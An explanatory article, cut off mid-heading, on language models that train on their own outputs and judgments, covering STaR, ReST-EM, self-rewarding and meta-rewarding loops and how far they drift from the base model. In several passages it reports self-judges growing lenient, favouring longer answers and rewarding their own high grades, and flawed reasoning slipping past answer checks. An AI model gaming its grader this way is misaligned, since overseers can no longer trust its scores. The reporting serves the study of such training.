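# Language models that train on their own outputs and judgments, and how far they drift from the base model

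## How a self-improvement loop works and what drift means

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers have mostly improved such models with material that people prepare, such as sample answers, corrections, and judgments of which of two replies is better. In self-improvement, the model's own outputs replace much of this material. The model answers questions, the answers are scored, and training on the scored answers produces a new version of the model, which repeats the process. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice as autonomous, meaning that nobody annotates or corrects while the loop runs, and continuous, meaning that each round builds on the results of earlier ones.

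The motive is partly to save money, since expert annotation is expensive. Another motive is the worry that once a model nears the level of its annotators, their feedback carries little information. The field is young and crowded. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) gathered 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026, though the search favoured recent work.

A self-improvement loop may raise a model's benchmark scores, but it also moves the model away from its starting point. This movement is called drift, and there is more than one kind.

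### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reward

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a very large body of text, most of it written by people, through the model and adjust its parameters to make each next token in the text more probable. The resulting model imitates its sources, including their faults. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

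Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are questions with good answers, and each training step makes the model more likely to give those answers. A model trained this way on instructions and responses is called instruction-tuned.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers to copy. The model produces an answer, the training procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and the update makes highly rewarded answers more probable. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rewards based on human preferences from task rewards, which help a model at a specific job. A task reward can be as simple as 1 when the final answer matches a known one and 0 otherwise. For open-ended writing, developers usually train a second network, called a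 reward model, on many pairs of answers labeled with the one a person chose. The reward model then scores new answers.

A proxy reward is any score that training maximises in place of the quality people want. A check of the final answer is one example, because a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning and still score 1. A reward model's score is another, because it only estimates what people would have chosen.

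### Four steps, repeated

The base model of a loop is whatever model the loop starts from, purely pretrained or already instruction-tuned. If it is $M_0$, the loop produces a sequence

$$M_0 \rightarrow M_1 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow M_T$$

and round $t$, which turns $M_{t-1}$ into $M_t$, has four steps.

1. Generate: sample several answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ from $M_{t-1}$ to each question $x$. In some loops a model writes $x$ as well.
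2. Score: attach a number $r(x, y_i)$, or at least an ordering, to the answers.
3. Select: use the scores to decide what the training step gets.
4. Update: change the parameters to obtain $M_t$.

Loops differ in how they select answers to train on. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) keeps only the correct answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) samples four answers and pairs the highest-scored with the lowest-scored. Loops that use reinforcement learning often keep every answer and weight each one by its score.

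Papers number their rounds differently, which makes them harder to compare. Yuan and colleagues call the pretrained model $M_0$ and the same model after supervised fine-tuning $M_1$, so their loop starts at $M_1$. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) present a method called SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, and their "iteration 0" already includes a full update.

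Drift also depends on which model each update starts from. SPIN continues training the latest model, while STaR fine-tunes the original pretrained model afresh on the newest data each round. The tenth STaR model is therefore one fine-tuning run away from the base model, even though the ninth model generated its training data.

### Measuring distance

The usual measure of how far a trained model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same possible answers,

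$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the value is zero only when the distributions are equal. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the base model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After training the figures are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The divergence of the trained model from the base model is

$$0.8\log\tfrac{0.8}{0.5}+0.15\log\tfrac{0.15}{0.3}+0.05\log\tfrac{0.05}{0.2}\approx 0.20 \text{ nats}.$$

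Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.25, so the order matters, especially at the extremes. If the trained model always gives the first answer, its divergence from the base model is only 0.69 nats when the trained model comes first, the order that training penalties normally use. In the reverse order the divergence is infinite, because the trained model never gives two of the base model's answers. A model can therefore lose much of its variety and still have a modest KL divergence.

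Divergence from the base model also adds up with the length of an answer, because the probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens, so per-token and per-answer figures are not directly comparable.

### Two ways to update

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning ("policy" is the field's word for the model as a chooser of outputs) follows the rule

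$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\,\big],$$

where $\pi(y|x)$ is the model's probability of answer $y$ to question $x$. In words: sample answers, then push up the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. With a 0-or-1 reward the wrong answers drop out of the sum, which is why Zelikman and colleagues can describe their filter-and-fine-tune loop as an approximation to a policy gradient. Many recent loops use a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the average of its group. If two of four sampled answers earn 1 and two earn 0, the average is 0.5, and the update pushes the right answers up and the wrong ones down. If all four earn the same, the question teaches the model nothing.

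Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so that training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact optimum of this objective:

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The trained model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. If the first of the three answers from before gets a reward of 1, the others get 0, and $\beta = 1$, the first answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If the reference stays fixed at the base model, the optimum remains 0.73 however many rounds follow. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, as SPIN does, the reweightings multiply, and three rounds with the same reward raise the probability to 0.95. Real training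 does not reach the optimum each round, so these numbers are idealised. In general, though, a penalty against a moving reference limits the size of each step but does not limit the total distance from the base model.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. It needs pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and it minimises

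$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range 0 to 1. Each step raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one, with more force on pairs that the current model orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In the account of *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the KL constraint is still there, but implicitly, through the reference model in the two ratios.

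### Three kinds of drift

A loop can change a model's output probabilities, its abilities, and the standard it or its judge uses to score answers. These often change together, but they don't have to.

Asked "What is 17 × 6?", a base model might reply half the time with a bare "102" and half the time with a full sentence containing 102. After some rounds of self-training, the probability of the bare reply rises to 0.95. The KL divergence of the trained model from the base model is then 0.49 nats. Both replies are correct, so accuracy hasn't changed, and a judge that checks only correctness gives the same scores as before.

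On a harder question, the base model might put 0.51 on the right answer and 0.49 on a wrong one. If training reverses the two, the divergence is below 0.001 nats, but a benchmark that uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, would record a right answer before training and a wrong one after. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses greedy decoding. No ability can change if every output probability stays the same. In practice, however, researchers measure divergence on some prompts and ability on others, so a model whose answers to the training questions have barely changed may still have got worse at French.

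When the judge is a separate network, the scoring standard can change while the model that answers stays the same. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains three networks in turn: a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver that answers them and a Judge that scores the answers. The Solver's weights do not change while the Judge trains, so the same answer can get a different score from one round to the next. The separation is less clean with a self-judge (the trained model, or a copy of it, scoring its own answers), because a grade is itself an output. Even so, the grade for the bare answer "102" may fall from 4 to 2 while the model's replies to ordinary questions stay the same. When the judge is live, meaning it is updated along with the model, the average score may therefore rise because the answers have improved or because the judge has become more lenient.

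### What comes from outside

Names like "self-rewarding" and "zero data" suggest a closed system. The table compares some of the main designs, including methods that score an answer by how often the model's other samples agree with it or by how confident the model is. R-Zero, for example, has a model write its own questions and treats the majority answer as correct.

| Method | Who writes the questions | Who or what scores | Reference model | What enters from outside |
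|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues | Existing datasets | Match with a known answer | None; each round retrains the original model | Questions, answers, a few worked examples |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models, by Yuan and colleagues | A fixed chat model, prompted with examples | The model in training, using a written rubric | Last round's model, in DPO's usual form | 3,200 human-written examples, human rankings, the rubric |
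| SPIN, by Chen and colleagues | Existing dialogue dataset | Nobody; the dataset's answer always counts as better | Last round's model | 50,000 questions with target answers |
| Agreement and confidence methods | A question set, or the model (R-Zero) | Majority vote or the model's own certainty | Differs by method | Often the questions |
| Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues | The model | A Python interpreter | None in the stated objective | Interpreter, three task types, one seed program |
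| Language Self-Play, by Kuba and colleagues | The model | An outside reward model, plus a rubric applied by the reference model | The starting model, fixed | Reward model, task templates |
| J-Zero, by Chu and colleagues | A Challenger model | A reward model that the loop keeps training | A reference copy, through a KL term | The reward model's starting weights |

The last column is never empty, and its entries are larger than they look. Language Self-Play has "data-free" in its title and J-Zero has "zero data". Both claims are true of the questions, but both judges start from reward models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the training data for that series at 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated, from a process that combined human supervision with language-model judges working under human guidance. The loops can run without collecting new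 human preferences because their judges have already been trained on old ones. J-Zero's Judge also keeps learning from pairs that the loop produces, so its dependence on the earlier data may weaken with time.

Chen and colleagues describe SPIN's target answers as human-annotated, but OpenAI's Turbo APIs generated the dialogues in their experiments, so people contributed only indirectly.

Of the loops in the table, Absolute Zero comes closest to running without human input. Zhao and colleagues supplied one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged, and report that the model could have started without it. Still, people chose the three kinds of task and wrote the prompts and the safety filter, and the loop starts from pretrained models. Pretraining affected the results, as the same loop raised average maths scores by 10.9 points when it started from a general 7-billion-parameter model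 and by 15.2 points when it started from a sibling specialised in code.

Yang and colleagues state that "self" does not exclude teacher models, verifiers or reward models. According to *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026), many self-evolving methods still need demonstrations, labels, environmental feedback or verifiers.

An anchor is anything from outside the loop that limits how the model can change, such as a set of labelled answers, a proof checker, a rubric, a document collection or a fixed reference model. Some designers add anchors on purpose. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) prompts its question-writing model with a few human examples, which the paper also calls anchors, and mixes human questions in with the synthetic ones. Chen, Wang and Qu's main distinction is between bounded improvement, which is judged by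 a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended improvement, in which the system also rewrites its own criteria. They classify nearly all of their 1,250 papers as bounded. One annotator sorted the papers with the help of keyword rules, so the proportion is rough, but it fits the table.

Distance from the base model matters because much of what people know about a model's behaviour rests on the human text it was trained on. Pretraining makes a model's answers mostly resemble things people write, which makes its mistakes and manners predictable. The tools used to check answers also depend on the model staying close to its base. Rafailov and colleagues justify the KL penalty partly by arguing that a reward model is accurate only near the answers it was fitted to, and Kuba and colleagues report that in self-play the penalty also keeps the question-writing side from producing meaningless adversarial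 strings. Staying close is not good in itself, since a model that never moved would keep asserting the popular misconception in half of its answers. But what people have learned about $M_0$ applies to $M_T$ only as far as the two still resemble each other, and a benchmark score does not measure that resemblance.

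## Learning from one's own correct answers

The simplest way to score an answer is to compare it with a known one. Datasets of questions and answers are common, but datasets that include the reasoning are rare and expensive because somebody has to write every step. In STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner that Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, the model writes the missing reasoning, and the method keeps only the reasoning that leads to the known answer.

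### STaR

The method runs in rounds and needs a pretrained model, a set of questions with answers, and a prompt containing about ten questions with reasoning written by people.

1. The current model gets the worked examples followed by a new question, and writes one piece of reasoning and a final answer.
2. If the final answer matches the known one, the reasoning goes into the training set.
3. If it does not match, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt as a hint. Reasoning that now ends at the correct answer also goes into the training set, but without the hint, as though the model had found it unaided.
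4. Fine-tuning starts from the original pretrained model and uses everything kept in this round. The result generates the data for the next round.

Step 3 is included because the filter in step 2 leaves the model nothing to learn from on the questions it fails. Zelikman and colleagues found that without the hint, the model eventually stopped solving new questions and stopped improving.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right when given only worked examples in the prompt. One round with hints raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%, against 76.3% for a baseline trained on 10,000 sums without any reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples and 60.0% after ordinary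 fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR reached 68.8% without the hint and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about thirty times larger. These scores slightly overstate the method's performance, because Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until it levelled off and reported the best result.

The gain was smaller on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7% after 46 rounds, and hinted answers covered only an extra 0.5% of the training questions. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters gets 88% on the same benchmark before any self-training.

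### ReST-EM, the larger version

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar loop on PaLM 2, a family of much larger models, in *Beyond Human Data* (2023). Their method, ReST-EM, drops the hint and randomly samples many solutions to each question. It draws 32 for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 64 for each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS set. It checks the mathematics against known answers and the programs against test cases. As in STaR, each round of fine-tuning starts again from the base model.

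Test accuracy rose by about 6 points on both sets. Singh and colleagues also compared training on one human-written solution per question with training on one of the model's own, using the roughly 5,000 MATH questions for which the model had found a correct solution. They found that the model's own solutions gave better results, and guess that this is because text the model wrote is closer to what it would already produce, so training has less to change.

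The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, an older statistical method that alternates between two steps. Let $O=1$ mean that an answer is a success, and let $\pi$ be the current model. The quantity to maximise is the log of the chance that a sampled answer succeeds, which is a sum over every possible answer and therefore impossible to compute. For any other distribution $q$ over answers, however, there is a lower bound:

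$$\log \Pr(O=1\,|\,x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log \Pr(O=1\,|\,x,y)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

The expectation step holds the model fixed and finds the $q$ that maximises the bound, which is $q(y|x)\propto r(x,y)\,\pi(y|x)$. With a reward of 0 or 1, that means sampling from the model and throwing away the wrong answers. The maximisation step holds $q$ fixed and trains the model to imitate it, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers. Neither step can lower the bound, so if both were exact, the average log pass rate would never fall on the training questions, though it could on others.

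### How far a perfect filter moves the model

The formula for $q$ also gives the distance from the base model. Let $\pi_0$ be the base model and let $p$ be its pass rate on a question, meaning the total probability it gives to correct answers. Filtering removes the wrong answers and scales up the correct ones so that they sum to 1, so each correct answer has probability $q(y|x)=\pi_0(y|x)/p$. Then

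$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} q(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y|x)/p}{\pi_0(y|x)}=\log\frac{1}{p}.$$

If the base model solves a question one time in five, $p=0.2$ and the filtered distribution is $\log 5\approx 1.61$ nats from the base model. If it solves the question nine times in ten, the distance is 0.11 nats. The distance doesn't depend on how many different correct answers there are or how long they are. Over a 500-token solution, 1.61 nats is about 0.003 nats per token, so a model can go from usually failing a question to always solving it while hardly changing any single word choice.

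This is also the smallest distance possible. For any model $\pi$ that always answers the question correctly,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\frac{1}{p}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q),$$

and the last term is never negative. If a trained model solves everything and sits 4 nats from the base on a question with $p=0.2$, then 2.4 of those nats come from changes that correctness did not require, such as a new style or the loss of some ways of solving the problem. The filtered distribution itself makes no such changes. If the base model uses algebra twice as often as trial and error among its correct solutions, so does $q$.

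An ideal second round would therefore add nothing. After the first round the model's pass rate on the question is 1, so the filter rejects nothing and $\log(1/1)=0$. GRPO would also add nothing, since every sampled answer now earns the same reward. A question with $p=0$ yields no correct answers to train on, and a question with a very small $p$ often yields none either. With 32 samples and a pass rate of 1%, the chance of finding no correct answer is 72%.

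### What makes real rounds differ

Real fine-tuning does not reach $q$ on every question. It also uses one set of parameters for all questions, so training on solved questions can raise the pass rate on unsolved ones, whose correct answers then become training data in the next round. For example, in STaR's arithmetic runs without hints, accuracy on sums of a given length stayed poor until the model had become good at sums one digit shorter, and then it rose.

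Singh and colleagues tested whether repeated rounds do more than a bigger first round. They drew three times as many solutions per problem from the base version of PaLM 2-L, the largest model they used, and trained once. The resulting model scored 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. The differences are small, and repeating the runs to measure the noise would have been too expensive. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered test accuracy while training accuracy kept climbing. Singh and colleagues suspect the model overfit to a small set of problems.

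Checking the final answer also lets through wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly on a five-option question 10% of the time and otherwise guesses uniformly at random. It is right 28% of the time, and 64% of the solutions that pass the filter are guesses. The KL divergence is $\log(1/0.28)$ whether or not the reasoning that passes is sound, so the problem can't be detected from the distance to the base model. When Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling with more randomness in place of the hint, more samples reached the right answer by bad reasoning, and on arithmetic the working the model had learned to write gradually became meaningless. The hint carries a similar risk. Singh and colleagues dropped it because in early experiments it produced many more solutions with correct answers and incorrect reasoning.

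However, there is some evidence that STaR's filter improved the reasoning as well as the answers. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to prefer the explanations written after training. The test was small and measured how convincing the explanations looked to people.

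Easy questions can also dominate the training data. With 32 samples per question, a question with a pass rate of 0.9 supplies about 29 correct solutions, while one with a pass rate of 0.05 supplies one or two. The easy question gets about 18 times the weight, although the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 solutions per question, which would reduce the ratio in this example to about 6.

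The model that each round starts from also matters. Singh and colleagues compared fine-tuning the base model afresh each round with continuing from the previous round's model. Scores on APPS were similar, but the model that started afresh did substantially better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the training data. Continued training had reduced some general ability that the APPS score did not reflect. Zelikman and colleagues noticed that the style of STaR's reasoning drifted from the original worked examples even with a fresh start each round, and that keeping those examples in the prompt while sampling greatly reduced this drift.

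### Whether gains compound over rounds

If the gains compounded, later rounds would keep adding about as much as early ones, or the model would start solving problems it couldn't solve before. A loop might instead only shift probability towards solutions the model could already find, which researchers call sharpening. Pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k is correct, help to tell these apart. Sharpening raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k for large k roughly unchanged.

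*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tests how close a training loop without labels can come to training on true labels. Its main task is a logic puzzle called Knights and Knaves, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who from their statements. The puzzles have exact solutions and get harder as more people are added. The base model was Gemma 3 4B, an instruction-tuned Google model. For each puzzle, it wrote 8 answers and judged each one 16 times. An answer counted as good or bad only when enough of the judgments agreed, and the good and bad answers were paired for DPO. A comparison run replaced the model's judgments with the answer key. Training used puzzles with two or three people, and testing used puzzles with up to eight.

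| Self-judged rounds | Puzzles, pass@1 | Puzzles, pass@32 | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 93.8% |
| 1 | 40.7% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 78.2% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 44.1% | 78.8% | 78.3% | 94.0% |

On the puzzles, the three rounds added 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points, and pass@32 barely changed. Even the small later gains are probably overstated, because the puzzle figures are the best of several settings for how much agreement a judgment needed. In the third round, the other three settings gave between 40.4% and 42.6%, all below the second round's best.

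A single round with the answer key reached 46.6%, more than three successive self-judged rounds did. Qi and colleagues also ran pairs of rounds, the first on puzzles with two or three people and the second on puzzles with four or five. Self-judged training followed by the answer key reached 53.3%, the same as using the answer key in both rounds. With the order reversed, the best result was 48.0%. So self-judgment worked as well as the answer key in the first round, but it added little once the model had trained on true labels.

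The gap depended on model size. When the 12-billion-parameter Gemma also criticised and rewrote its wrong answers before training, it reached 52.8%, against 53.6% with the answer key. The 1-billion-parameter version stayed at 7.8% after the same procedure. Qi and colleagues think larger models give more useful criticism, though the 12B result comes from one round on one kind of puzzle. Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model from another family, reached 19.4%, against 30.6% with the answer key.

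Average scores of this kind do not show which problems a model gained and which it lost. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through three rounds of training on Qwen3-8B. They also ran the same evaluation on a frozen copy of the model to measure how much results change without training. When they judged each problem by one greedy answer, the frozen copy seemed to gain 6 problems out of 200 and lose 9. Most of these flips came from how the inference system batches requests, though some remained when requests went through one at a time.

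The usual test for new ability was also unreliable. It counts a problem as newly reachable if the base model never solved it in 128 attempts and the trained model solved it at least once. By that test, the frozen model "gained" 7 of the 25 problems it had not previously solved on AIME, a hard mathematics contest, each through a single lucky sample. Requiring two successes removed all 7, but the false-positive rate was still 5.8% across 110 comparisons between frozen evaluations.

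Xu and colleagues therefore pooled eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested each problem's change against that baseline. This test found no changes in the frozen model. They then trained on the same stream of problems with different sources of correct answers. One run was STaR with an answer key, others used a majority vote among the model's own samples, and a positive control used solutions from gpt-oss-120b, a much stronger open model from OpenAI. All the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

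STaR raised accuracy on 60 AIME problems from 17.7% to 19.5%, while the stronger teacher added 13 to 16 points in each of three runs. The contrast was sharpest on the 22 problems that the base model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. The teacher improved accuracy on 8 to 11 of these, and STaR on 2. This is unsurprising given the derivation above. At a pass rate of 5 in 1,408, a set of 32 samples contains a correct solution about 11% of the time, and a model that always solved the problem must be at least 5.6 nats from the base. The teacher's correct solutions don't depend on the base model sampling them. Xu and colleagues caution that the teacher's lead was not statistically significant on the 10 problems that the base model never solved.

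STaR also made the model worse on some problems. On 1,163 problems chosen because the base model solves them about half the time, it raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but 106 problems went from solved to unsolved. When the frozen model was evaluated repeatedly, a median of 8 problems did so. More than half of the 106 losses were larger than any change seen in the frozen model, so most of them cannot be noise. STaR still gained more problems than it lost in all three runs, but the rise in average accuracy hid many losses. The results come from one model and only three rounds of training, and the selected problems exaggerate the losses one would see on an ordinary mix.

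Results look worse in longer runs. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model for 15 rounds. Their main loop was R-Zero, which labels answers by majority vote and has no answer key to check them against. Pass@1 on 500 held-out MATH problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4, fell to 38.3% by round 8 and ended at 28.9%. Pass@8 also fell, from 75.4% to 55.6%, which means the model could no longer find some solutions it had been able to find before. The paper's main comparison gives the untrained model 68% on MATH, so only the changes between rounds are informative here.

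To predict the decline, Wang and colleagues measure how much new material each round contains. They fit a small language model to all the text from the previous round, then compare how well it predicts that text and the new round's text. If the new text is no harder to predict, the round contains nothing new by this measure. In the main run this happened in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Accuracy also rose, levelled off and declined with STaR and the other methods they ran for 15 rounds, and each time the measure fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before the peak.

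That fits the idea that a model soon runs out of things to learn from its own answers, but ideally its performance would then level off, and these models got worse. Wang and colleagues argue that continued training on answers the model already produces concentrates it on its most confident ones and makes it lose the rest. Wrong majority labels probably contribute too, at least in R-Zero. Their measure cannot separate the two causes because it registers only whether text is new, so a round full of new mistakes would score well. It was still useful for deciding when to stop: halting once the value stayed low for two rounds in a row raised average accuracy across the runs from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of the result from using test scores to pick the best round.

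## Grading one's own answers against a written rubric

Some requests, such as a letter of condolence or advice about a noisy neighbour, have no answer key. For these, people can describe a good answer and have a language model check answers against the description, so that a page of rules replaces thousands of separate labels. If the same model writes and grades the answers, the method becomes a self-improvement loop.

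### Constitutional AI

The approach goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at the AI developer Anthropic trained a model to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harm. Instead, they wrote 16 principles, which they call a constitution. Under one principle, the better answer is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Their starting model had learned from human feedback only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests.

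1. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. It then criticises its answer in the light of a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it. This happens four times per prompt.
2. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones, produces a less harmful model.
3. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate pretrained model reads both, along with a principle, and chooses between A and B. The probabilities it gives to A and B become the label.
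4. These 182,831 machine-made comparisons, together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, train a reward model. Reinforcement learning then trains the less harmful model against it.

Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The feedback model and the reward model stay fixed while the assistant trains, and the procedure runs only once. People still supplied all the helpfulness labels.

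Bai and colleagues first tested whether models could judge answers, using 438 pairs that Anthropic's researchers had written and ranked. Larger models did better, especially when they reasoned before choosing, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Crowdworkers then made more than 18,000 comparisons between answers from different assistants. They rated the constitutional model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels of both helpfulness and harm.

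The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method. The crowdworkers in this test had instructions to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question. The workers who labelled the older model's training data had no such instruction, and their labels probably rewarded dodging.

The feedback model was also often overconfident. When it reasoned step by step, it nearly always gave one answer a probability close to 0 or 100%, and training on those labels made the assistant's replies more extreme. Bai and colleagues got better results when they limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Later work on self-judging also ran into overconfidence.

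### One network as writer and judge

In the training loop that Yuan and colleagues published in 2024, a single model writes answers, grades them and learns from the grades, so the judge changes as the model trains. They started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.

The 3,200 human-written examples taught the model to answer, but it also needed examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues made these from Open Assistant, a public collection in which people wrote several replies to each prompt and ranked them. A model fine-tuned on the 3,200 examples graded the replies, giving each a short justification and a score out of 5. They kept its grades only where the order of the scores matched the human ranking, which left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing. STaR filters its data in a similar way, but checks against an answer key instead of a ranking.

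The rubric gives an answer one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for answering its basic elements usefully, a fourth for being comprehensive, well organised and clearly written as an AI assistant, and a fifth for being expert and free of padding. The wording matters a great deal. Before the model had seen any grading examples, its order matched the human order on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with another five-point prompt that described the scores as levels of quality. The second figure is below chance, most likely because tied scores count as misses.

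In each round the model grades each of its four answers to a prompt three times and averages the scores. If the highest and lowest averages differ, those two answers become a DPO pair; otherwise the prompt is discarded. The first self-judged round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. Yuan and colleagues also tried adding only highly graded answers to the training data as examples to imitate, but this did not help.

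Yuan and colleagues used a judge from outside the self-training loop, Anthropic's Claude 2, to help decide when to stop training each model. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the latest answers with those from the previous checkpoint on 253 prompts.

The paper counts supervised fine-tuning as its first iteration, and two self-judged rounds followed. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 256 prompts, reading each pair in both orders. After one self-judged round, the model won 55.5% of comparisons against the fine-tuned model and lost 11.7%. After two, it won 47.7% against the one-round model and lost 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% before the self-judged rounds to 15.4% after one and 20.4% after two.

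The average answer length on AlpacaEval also rose, from 1,092 to 1,552 and then to 2,552. Model judges tend to favour longer answers, and in this rubric the point for comprehensiveness comes before any mention of padding. Scores on tests with answer keys stayed level or fell. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 60.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 57.7% after the second self-judged round, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 57.5% to 53.1%. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to training prompts that had little to do with such tests.

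"Self-Rewarding Language Models" acknowledges that the improvement "likely saturates in realistic scenarios". It calls its results preliminary because they come from a single setting, and says that response length may explain part of the gain. It does not study reward hacking or include a safety evaluation.

### Length and lenient grading

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the judge improves only if learning to answer also helps with grading. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge itself. The starting model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, which is first trained on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples. In each round the model writes seven answers per prompt and grades each answer eleven times. It then acts as a meta-judge, comparing two of its own grades for the same answer and picking the one it judges more accurate.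 The best and worst grades form a DPO pair, as do the best and worst answers.

Another change deals with length. The method treats answers with nearly the same score as equally good, then uses the shortest of the top group as the chosen answer and the longest of the bottom group as the rejected one. A setting $\rho$ fixes the width of the groups. For example, if the best of seven answers averages 4.8, the worst averages 3.8, and $\rho=0.4$, the method chooses the shortest answer above 4.4 and rejects the longest answer below 4.2.

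Length control kept the average answer on AlpacaEval near 2,000 characters over four rounds. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the advantage of longer answers, rose from 25.5% to 39.4%. The ordinary self-rewarding loop with the same length control reached 35.5%, so most of that gain did not depend on the meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the loop with the meta-judge ended at 29.1% and the ordinary loop at 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

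Training the judge also made it more lenient. Before the first round, the meta-judge preferred the grade with the higher score 63% of the time. After one round it did so 98% of the time, so training rewarded the judge for giving high scores. Its average score for answers from the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 within two rounds. Those answers came from the same unchanged model, so the rise reflects leniency, not better answers. With scores this close to the maximum, the judge also has little room to separate good answers from better ones. The last two rounds trained the model only to answer, not to judge. According to the paper, the meta-judge's tendency to favour whichever grade it read first held back further improvement.

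### Labels that are close to guesses

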